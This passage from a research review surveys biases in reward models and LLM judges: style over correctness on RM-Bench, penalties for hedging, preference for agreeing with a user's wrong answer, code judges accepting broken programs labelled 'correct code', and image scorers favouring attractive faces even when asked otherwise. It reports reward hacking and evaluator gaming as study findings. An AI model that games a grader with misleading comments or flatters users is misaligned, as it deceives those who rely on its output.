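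Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench using GPT-4o to write both answers in most pairs. Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a small case of this in RewardBench, the most widely used of the older benchmarks. In RewardBench's maths questions, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box while the rejected answer puts it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could choose correctly without doing any maths.

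RM-Bench has about 1,300 requests in four areas. For general questions, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its correct answers, and human annotators checked that the originals were correct and that the altered versions contained errors. For maths and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, the right response is to refuse a harmful request or to answer a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

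The table gives selected scores. The first four rows come from the original 2024 tests. The other four come from tests that a different team, Liu and colleagues, published in 2025 with their Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Reward Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 42.4 |
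| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| The same, experimental version | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

In 2024, 13 of the 20 best models scored below 50% on Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. The much-quoted figure of 46.6% is the score of the model that ranked first overall, not an average. That model scored only 28.4% on Hard pairs in maths, but much better results on safety raised its overall Hard score. Typical reward models of that year therefore usually scored a wrong answer above the right one when the wrong answer was better styled.

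SOLAR, a chatbot that the researchers tested as a scorer, was an exception. It did better when the wrong answer was the elaborate one, so it must have favoured plainer text. Its mediocre Normal score indicates that its top Hard score came partly from this preference and not from any special skill at finding errors.

Weak error detection explains much of the 2024 results. Nemotron-340B scores correctness and verbosity separately, but when Liu and colleagues plotted these scores for maths and code, right and wrong answers overlapped heavily even on correctness. In many pairs, style therefore determined which answer scored higher, as in the Schrödinger's cat example.

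The 2025 scores are very different. The main Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 gets 86.5% of Hard pairs right, and an experimental version also trained on discarded preference pairs with their labels reversed gets 93.5%. Liu and colleagues credit the 26 million carefully selected pairs they trained on. But the base model matters too, because Llama and Qwen versions of about the same size, trained on the same pairs, differ by 16 points on Hard. The shrinking gap between Easy and Hard also doesn't prove that newer models reward style less, because a model that penalises errors heavily will reject a polished wrong answer even if it still adds a bonus for polish.

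Later models haven't necessarily beaten these scores. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a reward model that writes out the differences between two answers before choosing. It labels each difference as material or immaterial, and length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. Its larger version averages 76.1% on RM-Bench, ahead of every model in the published comparison, but that comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose main Llama version had averaged 92.8% sixteen months earlier. Chen and colleagues report results by subject but not by difficulty, so they don't show how the model handles wrong answers that are well presented.

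A benchmark score matters only if it predicts what happens when developers use the reward model. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models from one series, each trained on a different dataset, and the chatbots trained with them. Reward models with higher Hard scores on general questions produced chatbots whose scores fell less when graders adjusted for style. However, the comparison covers only four reward models, and their datasets differed in other ways too.

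### Newer models can penalise length

A high Hard score could also hide a bias in the other direction. A reward model that penalises long answers will do well on pairs where the wrong answer is longer, as SOLAR did. Fein and colleagues looked for this bias in five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, a recent one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023.

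Their test is the one with padded answers to school maths problems. The table shows how often each model scored the right answer above a wrong one of ordinary length.

| Reward model | Right answer at ordinary length | Right answer padded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
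| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The OpenAssistant model showed the familiar bias towards long answers. It did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, and was accurate only when the right answer was also the longer one. The four newer models were biased towards shorter answers. For the AllenAI model, padding the right answer raised the share of wrong choices from about 19% to 44%. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data that developers had selected to discourage a preference for long answers.

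Penalising padding is reasonable, since few people want 477 words on a school maths problem and the Prolific voters usually preferred the shorter of two answers. The penalty becomes a problem when it is larger than the penalty for a wrong answer. Some padded answers may also have been worse in other ways, because a fairly small language model wrote them and may have made them confusing as well as longer.

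The reversal doesn't appear everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, scores from all five models still rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for the OpenAssistant model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. But longer answers there may be better, and the figures pool answers to different questions. A tighter comparison uses 64 answers to the same question from one small chatbot. On held-out maths questions, this comparison showed almost no relation between length and score for the four newer models, with correlations between −0.02 and +0.03. These models seem to penalise deliberate padding more than ordinary variation in length.

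Success on one set of planted errors evidently doesn't carry over fully to another. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 gets 95% of RM-Bench's Normal pairs right, but on the maths test's easier problems it picked the right answer over a wrong one of similar length only 75% of the time.

### The price of a hedge

The largest effect of wording that Fein and colleagues report came from adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before "the answer is". They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank a direct right answer first, a hedged right answer second, a hedged wrong answer third and a direct wrong answer last.

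The models' scores matched the first part of this order but not the rest. Across four sets of questions, a right answer beat a direct wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when it was hedged. The drop was 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer ones. With the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the hedged right answer won 26.5% of the time on maths questions, 46.3% on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge) and 66.8% on a set of factual questions. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the direct one higher, except for the AllenAI model on the factual questions.

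The models' preference for directness mostly doesn't weaken on questions where they rank the answers wrongly. This counts against one possible defence, that they prefer directness because they can identify the right answer and doubt is unwarranted, since the preference should then be weaker where they can't. On MMLU, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 preferred the direct form of the right answer on 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and on 98.6% of those it didn't.

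Hedging affects more than style because it tells the reader how far to trust the answer. The penalty is therefore more worrying, since a policy trained with such a reward could learn to stop expressing doubt. But Fein and colleagues collected no human votes on these pairs, so the experiment can't show that reward models penalise hedging more than people do. People might well have favoured the confident wrong answer too, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers overlooked errors in assertive text.

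Reward models can similarly favour agreement with the user over correctness. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion to each question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a false option, and kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. In the earlier comparison, reward models did not favour sycophantic answers more than people did, but those answers mostly differed in tone, whereas here the agreeable answer was false.

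### Familiar prose

People may have no equivalent of the last bias, a sensitivity to how closely an answer resembles the writing of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured resemblance with ten open language models. For each answer, they calculated how probable each model found the text, adjusted for its length, and then subtracted the median for the other nine:

resemblance to model m = (fit under m) − (median fit under the other models)

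The subtraction is needed because some text is easy for every model to predict. The result measures how much more typical an answer is of one model than of other models. The paper then correlates this number with the reward for 4,800 answers that 24 models wrote to real users' requests.

The effect is small. Ignoring signs, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. A few correlations were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

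That could mean that the reward models favour a familiar style, or that answers in that style tend to be better. The results for two Llama 2 chatbots are harder to explain by quality alone. Text typical of these chatbots tended to score higher with the OpenAssistant model (correlations of 0.14 and 0.16) and lower with the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 (−0.18 and −0.21). Both reward models scored the same answers, so at least one must have been responding to something other than quality.

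## What happens with code, where correctness can be tested?

Researchers can test whether a program is correct by running it on inputs with known outputs. They can also change how it looks without changing what it does, for example by editing comments or renaming variables. In prose, such changes often alter the content too.

However, tests can miss errors in code, as they did for the hurried judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Readable code is also easier to maintain, so preferring it is a problem mainly when it leads a rater to accept code that fails.

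### One program, several verdicts

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether superficial changes to a program alter an LLM judge's verdict on its correctness. They took problems from beginner programming contests and picked two submissions for each, one that solved the problem and one that ran but gave wrong answers. With 200 problems in each of five programming languages, they had 2,000 human-written programs. They removed the comments from every program. Each judge saw only the problem and the code, and reasoned step by step before saying whether the program was correct.

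They then made six changes, one at a time. Four each added a different comment, which called the code correct, attributed it to an expert, attributed it to a beginner, or misdescribed the task. The fifth replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, and the sixth inserted a function the program never uses. The table shows how often GPT-4o called Python programs correct after each change.

| Change | Working programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
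|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment: "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment: expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Random 24-letter names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Comment: beginner author | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comment: wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

The comment "correct code" is no evidence that a program works, but adding it raised the share of wrong programs that GPT-4o accepted from just over a third to about half. The effect was larger for Llama-3.1-70B, which accepted 16.5% of the wrong Python programs without the comment and 41.9% with it.

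These changes mostly affected how readily GPT-4o accepted any program, and had little effect on its ability to tell working programs from wrong ones. Its accuracy, averaged over working and wrong programs, was 73.9% at the start and stayed between 71% and 76% after every change. For Llama-3.1-70B, the false reassurance raised average accuracy from 66% to 71%, because the model had been rejecting half of the working programs. But the shift still matters when only some programs carry the comment, or when a policy can learn to add it to every program.

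The figures also give a rough indication of whether correctness outweighs comments. GPT-4o accepted wrong programs most often when a comment called them correct (49.0%), and it accepted working programs least often when a comment misdescribed the task (60.5%). It therefore still accepted working programs more often on average, even when the comments favored the wrong ones. In the same comparison, Llama-3.1-70B accepted only 24.5% of working programs and 41.9% of wrong ones. A comment that misdescribes the task is an extreme case, though, because it is a real flaw for anyone who has to maintain the program.

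The result for random names is more surprising. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Moon and colleagues varied the length of these names from one letter to 48. Compared with the programmers' own meaningful names, one-letter names made the judge slightly harsher, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, increasingly so as they got longer. They suggest that the judge associates long names with sophistication, but they didn't test this explanation. People probably find long random names harder to read.

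Unused functions had a similar effect once there were enough of them. Adding one did not consistently change the results across models and languages. With eight, Gemini accepted 53% of the wrong Python programs, up from 36.5%, and 89% of the working ones, up from 80%. Eight functions also made the programs more than five times as long, so the result may reflect the familiar preference for length.

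Asking the judge to write test cases before deciding helped only a little. Across the six changes, Gemini's verdicts on wrong programs shifted by an average of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 8.4 under the ordinary prompt, but its accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. The judge reasoned about the tests without running them, so a developer who can run the code has a much better remedy.

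Because the program's behaviour stays fixed, these experiments show cause and effect more clearly than most experiments on prose. They tested LLM judges from 2024 and early 2025, not reward models. They also include no human verdicts on the altered programs, and some people might also trust a comment that says "correct code".

### What developers weigh and what judges weigh

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with developers on code the developers requested themselves. Its method, TRACE, uses about 500 choices from each of three kinds of work. In code completion, an editor offers two ways to fill a gap in a file and the developer inserts one. In chat, the developer asks for code on Chatbot Arena and votes. In editing, the developer highlights code, describes a change and picks one of two results.

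Thirteen judges then chose between the same pairs. Seven were general-purpose language models, four were models trained for judging, and two were small reward models. Even after excluding pairs where a judge's choice changed with the order, the best judge matched the developer in only 68% of completions, 67% of chats and 56% of edits, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither reward model exceeded 61% on any kind of work, and one was close to chance on all three. In samples of 30 pairs, a majority of other people agreed with the developer's choice 83% of the time for completions, 70% for chats and 67% for edits.

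To find out what drove the choices, Mittal and colleagues drew up ten criteria for each kind of work, such as clarity, conciseness and error handling. GPT-4o proposed some of them and others came from engineers' notes. GPT-5.1 then marked which of the two answers did better on each criterion, or called it even. A logistic regression, the technique behind Arena's style control, estimated how much weight the developers gave each criterion, and a separate regression did the same for each judge. In outline:

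P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀))

Each s is 1 if B does better on a criterion, −1 if A does, and 0 if they are even. Each β is the weight on that criterion. Subtracting the developers' β from a judge's β shows how far the judge overweights or underweights the criterion. In code completion, GPT-5's weight on function was 0.574 higher than the developers'. If two completions differed only in function and developers were indifferent between them, that gap would lead GPT-5 to choose the more functional one 64% of the time.

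| Work | Criterion | Judges clearly above the developers' weight | Judges clearly below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Function and logic | 4 (by 0.52 to 0.69) | 0 |
| Completion | Clarity | 0 | 5 (by 0.50 to 0.92) |
| Chat | Explanation of the code | 4 (by 0.28 to 0.36) | 0 |
| Chat | Detail specific to the problem | 0 | 3 (by 0.63 to 0.74) |
| Editing | Clarity | 1 (by 0.49) | 2 (by 0.43 and 0.53) |

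In code completion, the judges put less weight on style than developers did. They gave more weight to whether the code seemed to do its job and less to whether it was easy to follow. Both reward models were among the four judges that overweighted function. Mittal and colleagues suggest that a judge can check logic from the code alone, while clarity may depend on a team's conventions, which the judge has no information about.

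Here, a judge "overweights" function if it gives function more weight than developers do, even if a good engineer should give it that much. A developer in the middle of a task may insert whichever completion is easier to read and discover a bug later. If so, a judge that gives function more weight could be better than developers' choices at identifying which completion works. The study can't show whether this is true because nobody ran the code, and GPT-5.1 decided which completion was more functional by reading it.

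The study's example shows how much depends on that reading. The task is to write a method, `stockSpan`, that takes a list of daily share prices. For each day, it counts the consecutive days, ending with that day, on which the price was no higher than that day's. Prices of 5, 3 and 4 would give 1, 1 and 2. One completion handles every day in the same loop. The other sets the first day's answer directly, with `out[0] = 1`, and starts its loop at the second day.

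GPT-5.1 marked the version with the explicit first line as clearer and the uniform loop as more functional. Of the eight judges that gave the same verdict in both orders, five chose the uniform loop, while the developer chose the explicit version. GPT-5.1 marked the explicit version down on function because it strayed from a "minimal functional pattern". That is a complaint about form, since setting the first value separately also solves the problem. At least in this pair, what the study counts as a preference for function looks more like a preference for tidy, uniform code.

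In chat about code, the tilt toward style resembles the one found in prose. Four LLM judges gave more weight to explanations of the code than developers did, despite instructions not to let length influence them. Developers gave more weight than the judges did to whether the answer used knowledge specific to their problem. Neither reward model differed clearly from the developers in the weight it gave to explanations, so this result concerns the LLM judges.

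The criterion closest to elegance is conciseness, which favors `return sum(xs)` over a four-line loop that adds up the same list. No model judge differed clearly from the developers on conciseness in any of the three kinds of work, though a modest difference could easily go unnoticed in 500 pairs.

The individual figures should be read with some caution. The study compares 13 judges on 30 criteria and reports 35 clear differences in 390 comparisons. With 95% confidence intervals, about 20 would appear by chance even if every judge weighed the criteria exactly as developers do. The comparisons also treat the developers' weights as exact, although they are rough estimates from 500 choices. If the estimate for clarity is too high, many judges will seem to undervalue clarity at once. Pooling the judges gives eight criteria with a significant gap, far more than chance would produce, but these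 results depend on the same estimates.

### Choosing between programs that do the same thing

Comparing programs that do the same thing is a cleaner way to study taste. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem. The programs in a pair differ in how heavily they are commented, how far they are split into functions, how readable they are, or how quickly their running time and memory use grow with input size. Seventy-three programmers rated the pairs from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with three ratings for each pair.

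One pair generates Fibonacci numbers. The first version has a single comment, and the second explains nearly every step. One programmer gave the pair a 5, strongly preferring the heavy commenting, and the other two gave it a 1. (Both versions crash if the input is zero, so programs that do the same thing don't necessarily work.)

Disagreement like this was normal. Two programmers rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with about 1.94 if both had picked from the six options at random. For comments, the average difference was 1.93, almost the same as random choice. This doesn't have to mean the ratings were careless, because programmers learn different habits from different projects. In a separate survey, 25 of them said that company and project requirements affect all four features. But a reward model normally gives a program one score regardless of who asked for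 it, and that score can't match every programmer's taste if their tastes vary this much.

The models' preferences were also inconsistent between descriptions and code. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that fitted those descriptions. The two choices matched only 25% of the time for GPT-5 mini, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so these three models tended to choose the program that fitted the description they had rejected.

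Some of that reversal may come from the order of the options. When the researchers swapped the order, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same option only 35% of the time, and GPT-5 mini 63%. Some smaller models always chose the option in the same position. Qwen3-8B scored 90% for consistency between words and code, but never kept its choice after a swap. A model's statement that it prefers well-commented code is therefore poor evidence about which programs it would choose.

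When five of the models rated the pairs on the programmers' scale, most chose the ends of the scale far more often than people did. The exception was GPT-5 mini, whose ratings had nearly the same overall spread as the programmers'. But it often disagreed with the programmers about individual pairs, and its ratings were an average of 1.85 points from their mean.

One of the four features, the growth in running time and memory, isn't purely a matter of taste, since a slow method can become unusable on large inputs. The researchers examined 20 randomly selected pairs testing this feature on which GPT-5 mini and at least one programmer disagreed. The model sometimes chose the less efficient program because it looked simpler, even though efficiency was more important, and sometimes based its choice on comments or readability when asked about efficiency. The sample was small and contained only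 disagreements, so it can't show how common this is across all the pairs.

### Do people vote for code that works?

Copilot Arena, the editor extension that supplied TRACE's code completions, ranks models by which suggestions programmers accept. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that these rankings correlate weakly or even negatively with the models' scores on popular tests of whether their code works.

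This doesn't mean that programmers prefer broken code. The tests mostly use self-contained problems, while the extension suggests a few lines in the middle of someone's file. In TRACE's sample, the two completions typically differed by about five lines. Several good models may fill such a small gap correctly, and the programmer would then choose between them for some other reason. The correlation also compares whole models, so it can't show whether anyone chose a failing completion over a working one.

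Zhong and colleagues propose that the missing factor is how well a model follows instructions about form. They wrote 30 instructions that software can check automatically, such as keeping lines under a certain length or laying out documentation in a certain style. They measured how often each of 31 models passed functional tests and how often it obeyed such an instruction. Then they compared a weighted mixture of the two with LMArena's ratings for coding, which draw on more than 800,000 votes:

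mixture = α × (instruction following) + (1 − α) × (function)

On practical programming tasks, the mixture of instruction following and functional correctness tracked the ratings best with α at 0.4 and the order of the models best with α at 0.7. Instruction following alone predicted that order better than functional correctness alone. On contest problems, functional correctness alone was the better predictor.

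The best mixture was bound to do at least as well as either score alone, because α can be 0 or 1. The voters also hadn't given these 30 instructions, so the instruction score may pick out models that are more careful in general. Keeping to a requested line length is also part of doing what the user asked. The result suggests that people vote for more than whether the code works, but it doesn't show that they vote for polish.

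The same experiments show that asking a model to follow instructions about form while it writes code can make the code less likely to work, even though a finished program's style can be changed without affecting what it does. Adding five such instructions to a practical task reduced the share of problems solved by an average of 5.8% relative to its original level. When the instructions came one at a time over a conversation, the reduction was 9.3%.

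People who vote after only reading code may also have trouble telling whether it works. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site that runs two models' programs and lets visitors use them, for example by playing two games or clicking through two web pages. The site waits until both programs are ready before showing either, so that a faster model doesn't gain an advantage. It collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months, and the ranking uses 4,731 votes.

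The ranking includes only conversations in which the code ran, so it can't show whether running the code changes people's votes. To find out, researchers would need votes on the same pairs of programs from people who could run them and people who couldn't. Zhuo and colleagues did test whether LLM judges predict the votes better when they see the output as well as the code. The judges could choose either program or a tie. Thirteen of the 15 judges did better with the output, and the two InternVL3 models did worse. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 58.7% to 66.2%.

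The voters' choices evidently depended on something that is easier to see in the output than in the code. This could be whether the program works or, since the output often includes a screenshot, whether it looks good. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's largest gain was on diagrams, from 56.4% to 76.5%, and a diagram's appearance is a large part of its function. Letting people run code therefore gives them better evidence of whether it works, but also lets them judge how the result looks.

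This conflict is clearest in web applications. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to explore each application as a software tester would, and then LLM judges to score its looks, its usability and how far it met the user's requirements. The score for looks predicted the other two poorly. Across individual applications, its correlation was only 0.36 with usability and 0.32 with meeting the requirements.

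The researchers compared the combined scores with human votes on 197 pairs of applications, after six annotators had reviewed every vote and corrected those that seemed careless. The scores and votes agreed on 168 pairs. Among the 50 pairs with the widest gaps in score, they disagreed on only one. In that pair, the human rater chose an application that had a polished, coherent page but crashed when the user entered the main game. The other application was a plainer Sudoku that worked.

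One disagreement in 50 doesn't show how often people put looks above function. Looks make up a third of the combined score, and in many of the 50 pairs the better-looking application may also have worked better. Measuring that preference would require counting only the pairs in which one application looked better and the other worked better, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many there were. They also note that the one disagreeing vote doesn't show how the rater weighed looks against function. The rater may have cared more about the design than the crash, or may have judged the opening page and never reached the game.

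### Elegance and validity in mathematical proofs

Proofs would allow a similar test. Mathematicians often praise a proof for its elegance, but a gap in the argument makes even an elegant proof invalid. Studies of how human graders or models weigh elegance against validity are hard to find. RM-Bench's maths questions don't test this, because they vary length and formatting and rely on an automatic check of each solution. A direct test would pair a clumsy but valid proof with an elegant one that contains a hidden error, and ask graders which is better and, separately, which is valid. The second question matters because a grader who picks the elegant proof may have missed the error, as Wu and Aji's crowd workers probably did with the mistakes in long answers.

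## Do image reward models put beauty above doing what was asked?

A generated image is correct if it matches the prompt (the user's written request) and has no visible faults, such as a third leg or a smeared face. A test suite can't check this as it can for a program, but a person can usually tell by looking. An image's beauty is separate from its correctness, so a beautiful image can still leave out something the user asked for.

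Beauty is also harder to separate from the task than bold type is from a written explanation, because most people who ask for a picture want it to look good. Preferring the prettier image becomes a problem when that image has a fault or ignores the request.

### Instructions to raters

Image preference data often mixes the two kinds of judgement, and the instructions to raters differ in how they rank them.

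Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected more than 500,000 choices through a public website. Visitors typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The site told them to click the image they personally preferred. Because they had written the prompts, they could decide how much a missing detail mattered.

For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 people to rank images for the Human Preference Dataset (HPD) and seven more to check their work. Under the guidelines, raters had to put the image with more aesthetic appeal and fidelity first, even if another image matched the prompt better. In one example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the first image showed a cat with elf ears instead of horns and the second was blurred and badly malformed, so raters had to put the elf-eared cat first. The match with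 the prompt mattered most when the images were about equally appealing.

In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators scored every image in ImageRewardDB from 1 to 7 on its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality before ranking the images. Fidelity meant that things had the form they should, such as a unicorn having one horn. It usually counted for more than the match with the prompt, but an image with a clearly better match could rank above one with slightly higher fidelity. Beauty was also part of the fidelity score, because the top mark required "beautiful and coordinated pictures" as well as no errors.

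A reward model that learns from HPD to prefer an attractive image to one that follows the prompt more closely has therefore partly learned what the dataset's instructions called for. But much of what those instructions rank above following the prompt is the absence of visible faults, which is part of correctness. The second cat, for example, lost because it was malformed rather than plain.

Kirstain and colleagues trained a reward model called PickScore on their data and compared it with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They noticed that PickScore often chose the more pleasing image, sometimes even when that image was less faithful to the prompt. Other researchers now treat such scores mainly as measures of appeal. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, groups PickScore and the HPD-trained scores under aesthetics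 and human preference, and uses separate rewards for how well an image matches the prompt.

### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether people rate an image higher when the face in it is attractive, and whether the wording of the instructions matters. They recruited 51 people through Prolific and kept the answers of 47.

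Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. Two faces in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, but participants believed that AI had generated all four. The researchers asked some participants to rank the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, participants rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

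The main test used only the two photographs in each set. Both were real, so someone judging fidelity had little reason to favour the better-looking person. Participants still tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). These p-values do not measure how large the preference was.

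The result resembles the halo effect, people's tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities. Faces that seemed trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence for this was weaker, and familiarity made no clear difference. Participants who took longer showed less bias, but this could have been due to chance.

The study has two weak points. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face highly may have led them to rate it as more attractive. Also, although none of the photographs carried the collection's "blurry" label, real photographs still differ in lighting and sharpness, so the faces rated more attractive may also have been better photographed.

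To see how the bias could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues replayed the participants' choices as 10,000 simulated Elo contests. When less attractive real faces (average rating 34.1) were matched against more attractive generated ones (67.9), the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which implies winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive (63.5 against 53.7), they led by only 12 points.

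The second lead is smaller partly because the faces differed less in attractiveness. But among participants asked about fidelity, the real faces scored no higher than the generated ones (1498.6 against 1501.4), even though they were also more attractive. These participants probably couldn't tell photographs from generated faces. If so, the 124-point gap doesn't show that people noticed a less realistic image and preferred it anyway. Mannering and colleagues chose pairs that differed in attractiveness, so they present the simulation as showing a possible weakness of leaderboards, not as a measurement of any real leaderboard.

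### From raters to reward models

Mannering and colleagues next tested five reward models trained on human preferences. They took 100 CelebA-HQ faces and used an image editor to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time, such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive". They edited each face four times for each of 40 attributes, which made 16,000 images. Every image had the same caption, "a photo of a face". They measured how closely the score tracked the strength of each edit.

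| Model | Correlation of "attractive" with score | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics (control) | 0.31 at most, in either direction | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP (control) | 0.27 at most, in either direction | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

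We can set limits for the two controls because "attractive" was not among their five strongest attributes. Several of the preference models started out as CLIP, so CLIP's result suggests that they picked up the link with attractiveness during preference training. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is a less clean control because, as Wu and colleagues describe, it learned from people's ratings of single images and so also had some exposure to human taste.

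ImageReward's weaker correlation fits the idea that rater instructions matter, since its guidelines gave the least weight to personal taste. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each face, the correlation disappeared for ImageReward but only shrank for most of the others. The five reward models also differ in design and training images, so comparing them can't establish that the instructions caused the difference.

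The edits may have changed more than attractiveness, since making a face more attractive can also make it younger or smoother. PickScore's correlation with "young" was 0.56. The researchers therefore also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, which were part of its training data. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections. That corresponds to about 12% of the variation in scores, so attractiveness is far from deciding the score, but 12% is a lot for a trait that isn't in the caption.

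ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored an attractive face with visible faults above an unattractive version of it with no obvious faults. Stable Diffusion v1.5, a generator from 2022, produced the attractive face, which had misshapen irises and odd teeth. GPT-Image-2, from 2026, produced the unattractive version. This is one hand-made example, so it shows that looks can outweigh faults but not how often they do.

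### A request for an unattractive face

The earlier captions did not specify attractiveness. The researchers then used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", which makes an attractive face clearly wrong. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the image generator unchanged but repeatedly adjusts its starting noise to raise a reward model's score. The reward model was HPSv2.1, which received the prompt as well as the image.

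A separate model rated attractiveness from 0 to 1. For the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. For SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. PixArt-α's images followed the request at first but stopped doing so as they were optimized for a higher reward.

Gender and age shifted too. In a smaller run of 300 images using prompts for unattractive, ordinary and attractive faces, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age became younger. Training a generator on the reward, instead of adjusting its noise, also made faces more attractive, younger and more often female.

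Mannering and colleagues could remove most of the link from the scores afterwards. Their correction adds a multiple of the face's estimated attractiveness (A) to the original score (S), plus a constant:

corrected score = S + β₀A + β₁

They chose the two β values to make the corrected score carry as little information about attractiveness as possible while staying close to the original score. They set the values using 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested them on another 9,000. Across four reward models, the correlations between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before correction, and none was above 0.11 afterward. The correlations before correction are mostly weaker than those in the editing experiment, probably because these images differed in many other ways and had more detailed prompts.

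The correction depends on a model that estimates attractiveness, which has its own biases, and it is meant only for prompts that don't mention attractiveness. The researchers tested it on finished images but did not train a generator with the corrected score. Changing the instructions to raters addresses the bias before it enters the data, but in the researchers' own study, asking about fidelity reduced it without eliminating it.

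### Deliberately unpretty pictures

A user may also want a whole picture to be blurred, gloomy or garish, as much art is. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models respect such requests. They took 300 plain captions of everyday scenes and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for two to four qualities that raters normally mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Image generators then made one picture from each plain caption and one from its rewritten version.

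Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten caption. The right choice was the picture that a large vision-language model judged to follow the caption better. That model's ratings agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.80).

| Model | Right choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L (no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L (no preference training) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | 83.5% |
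| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

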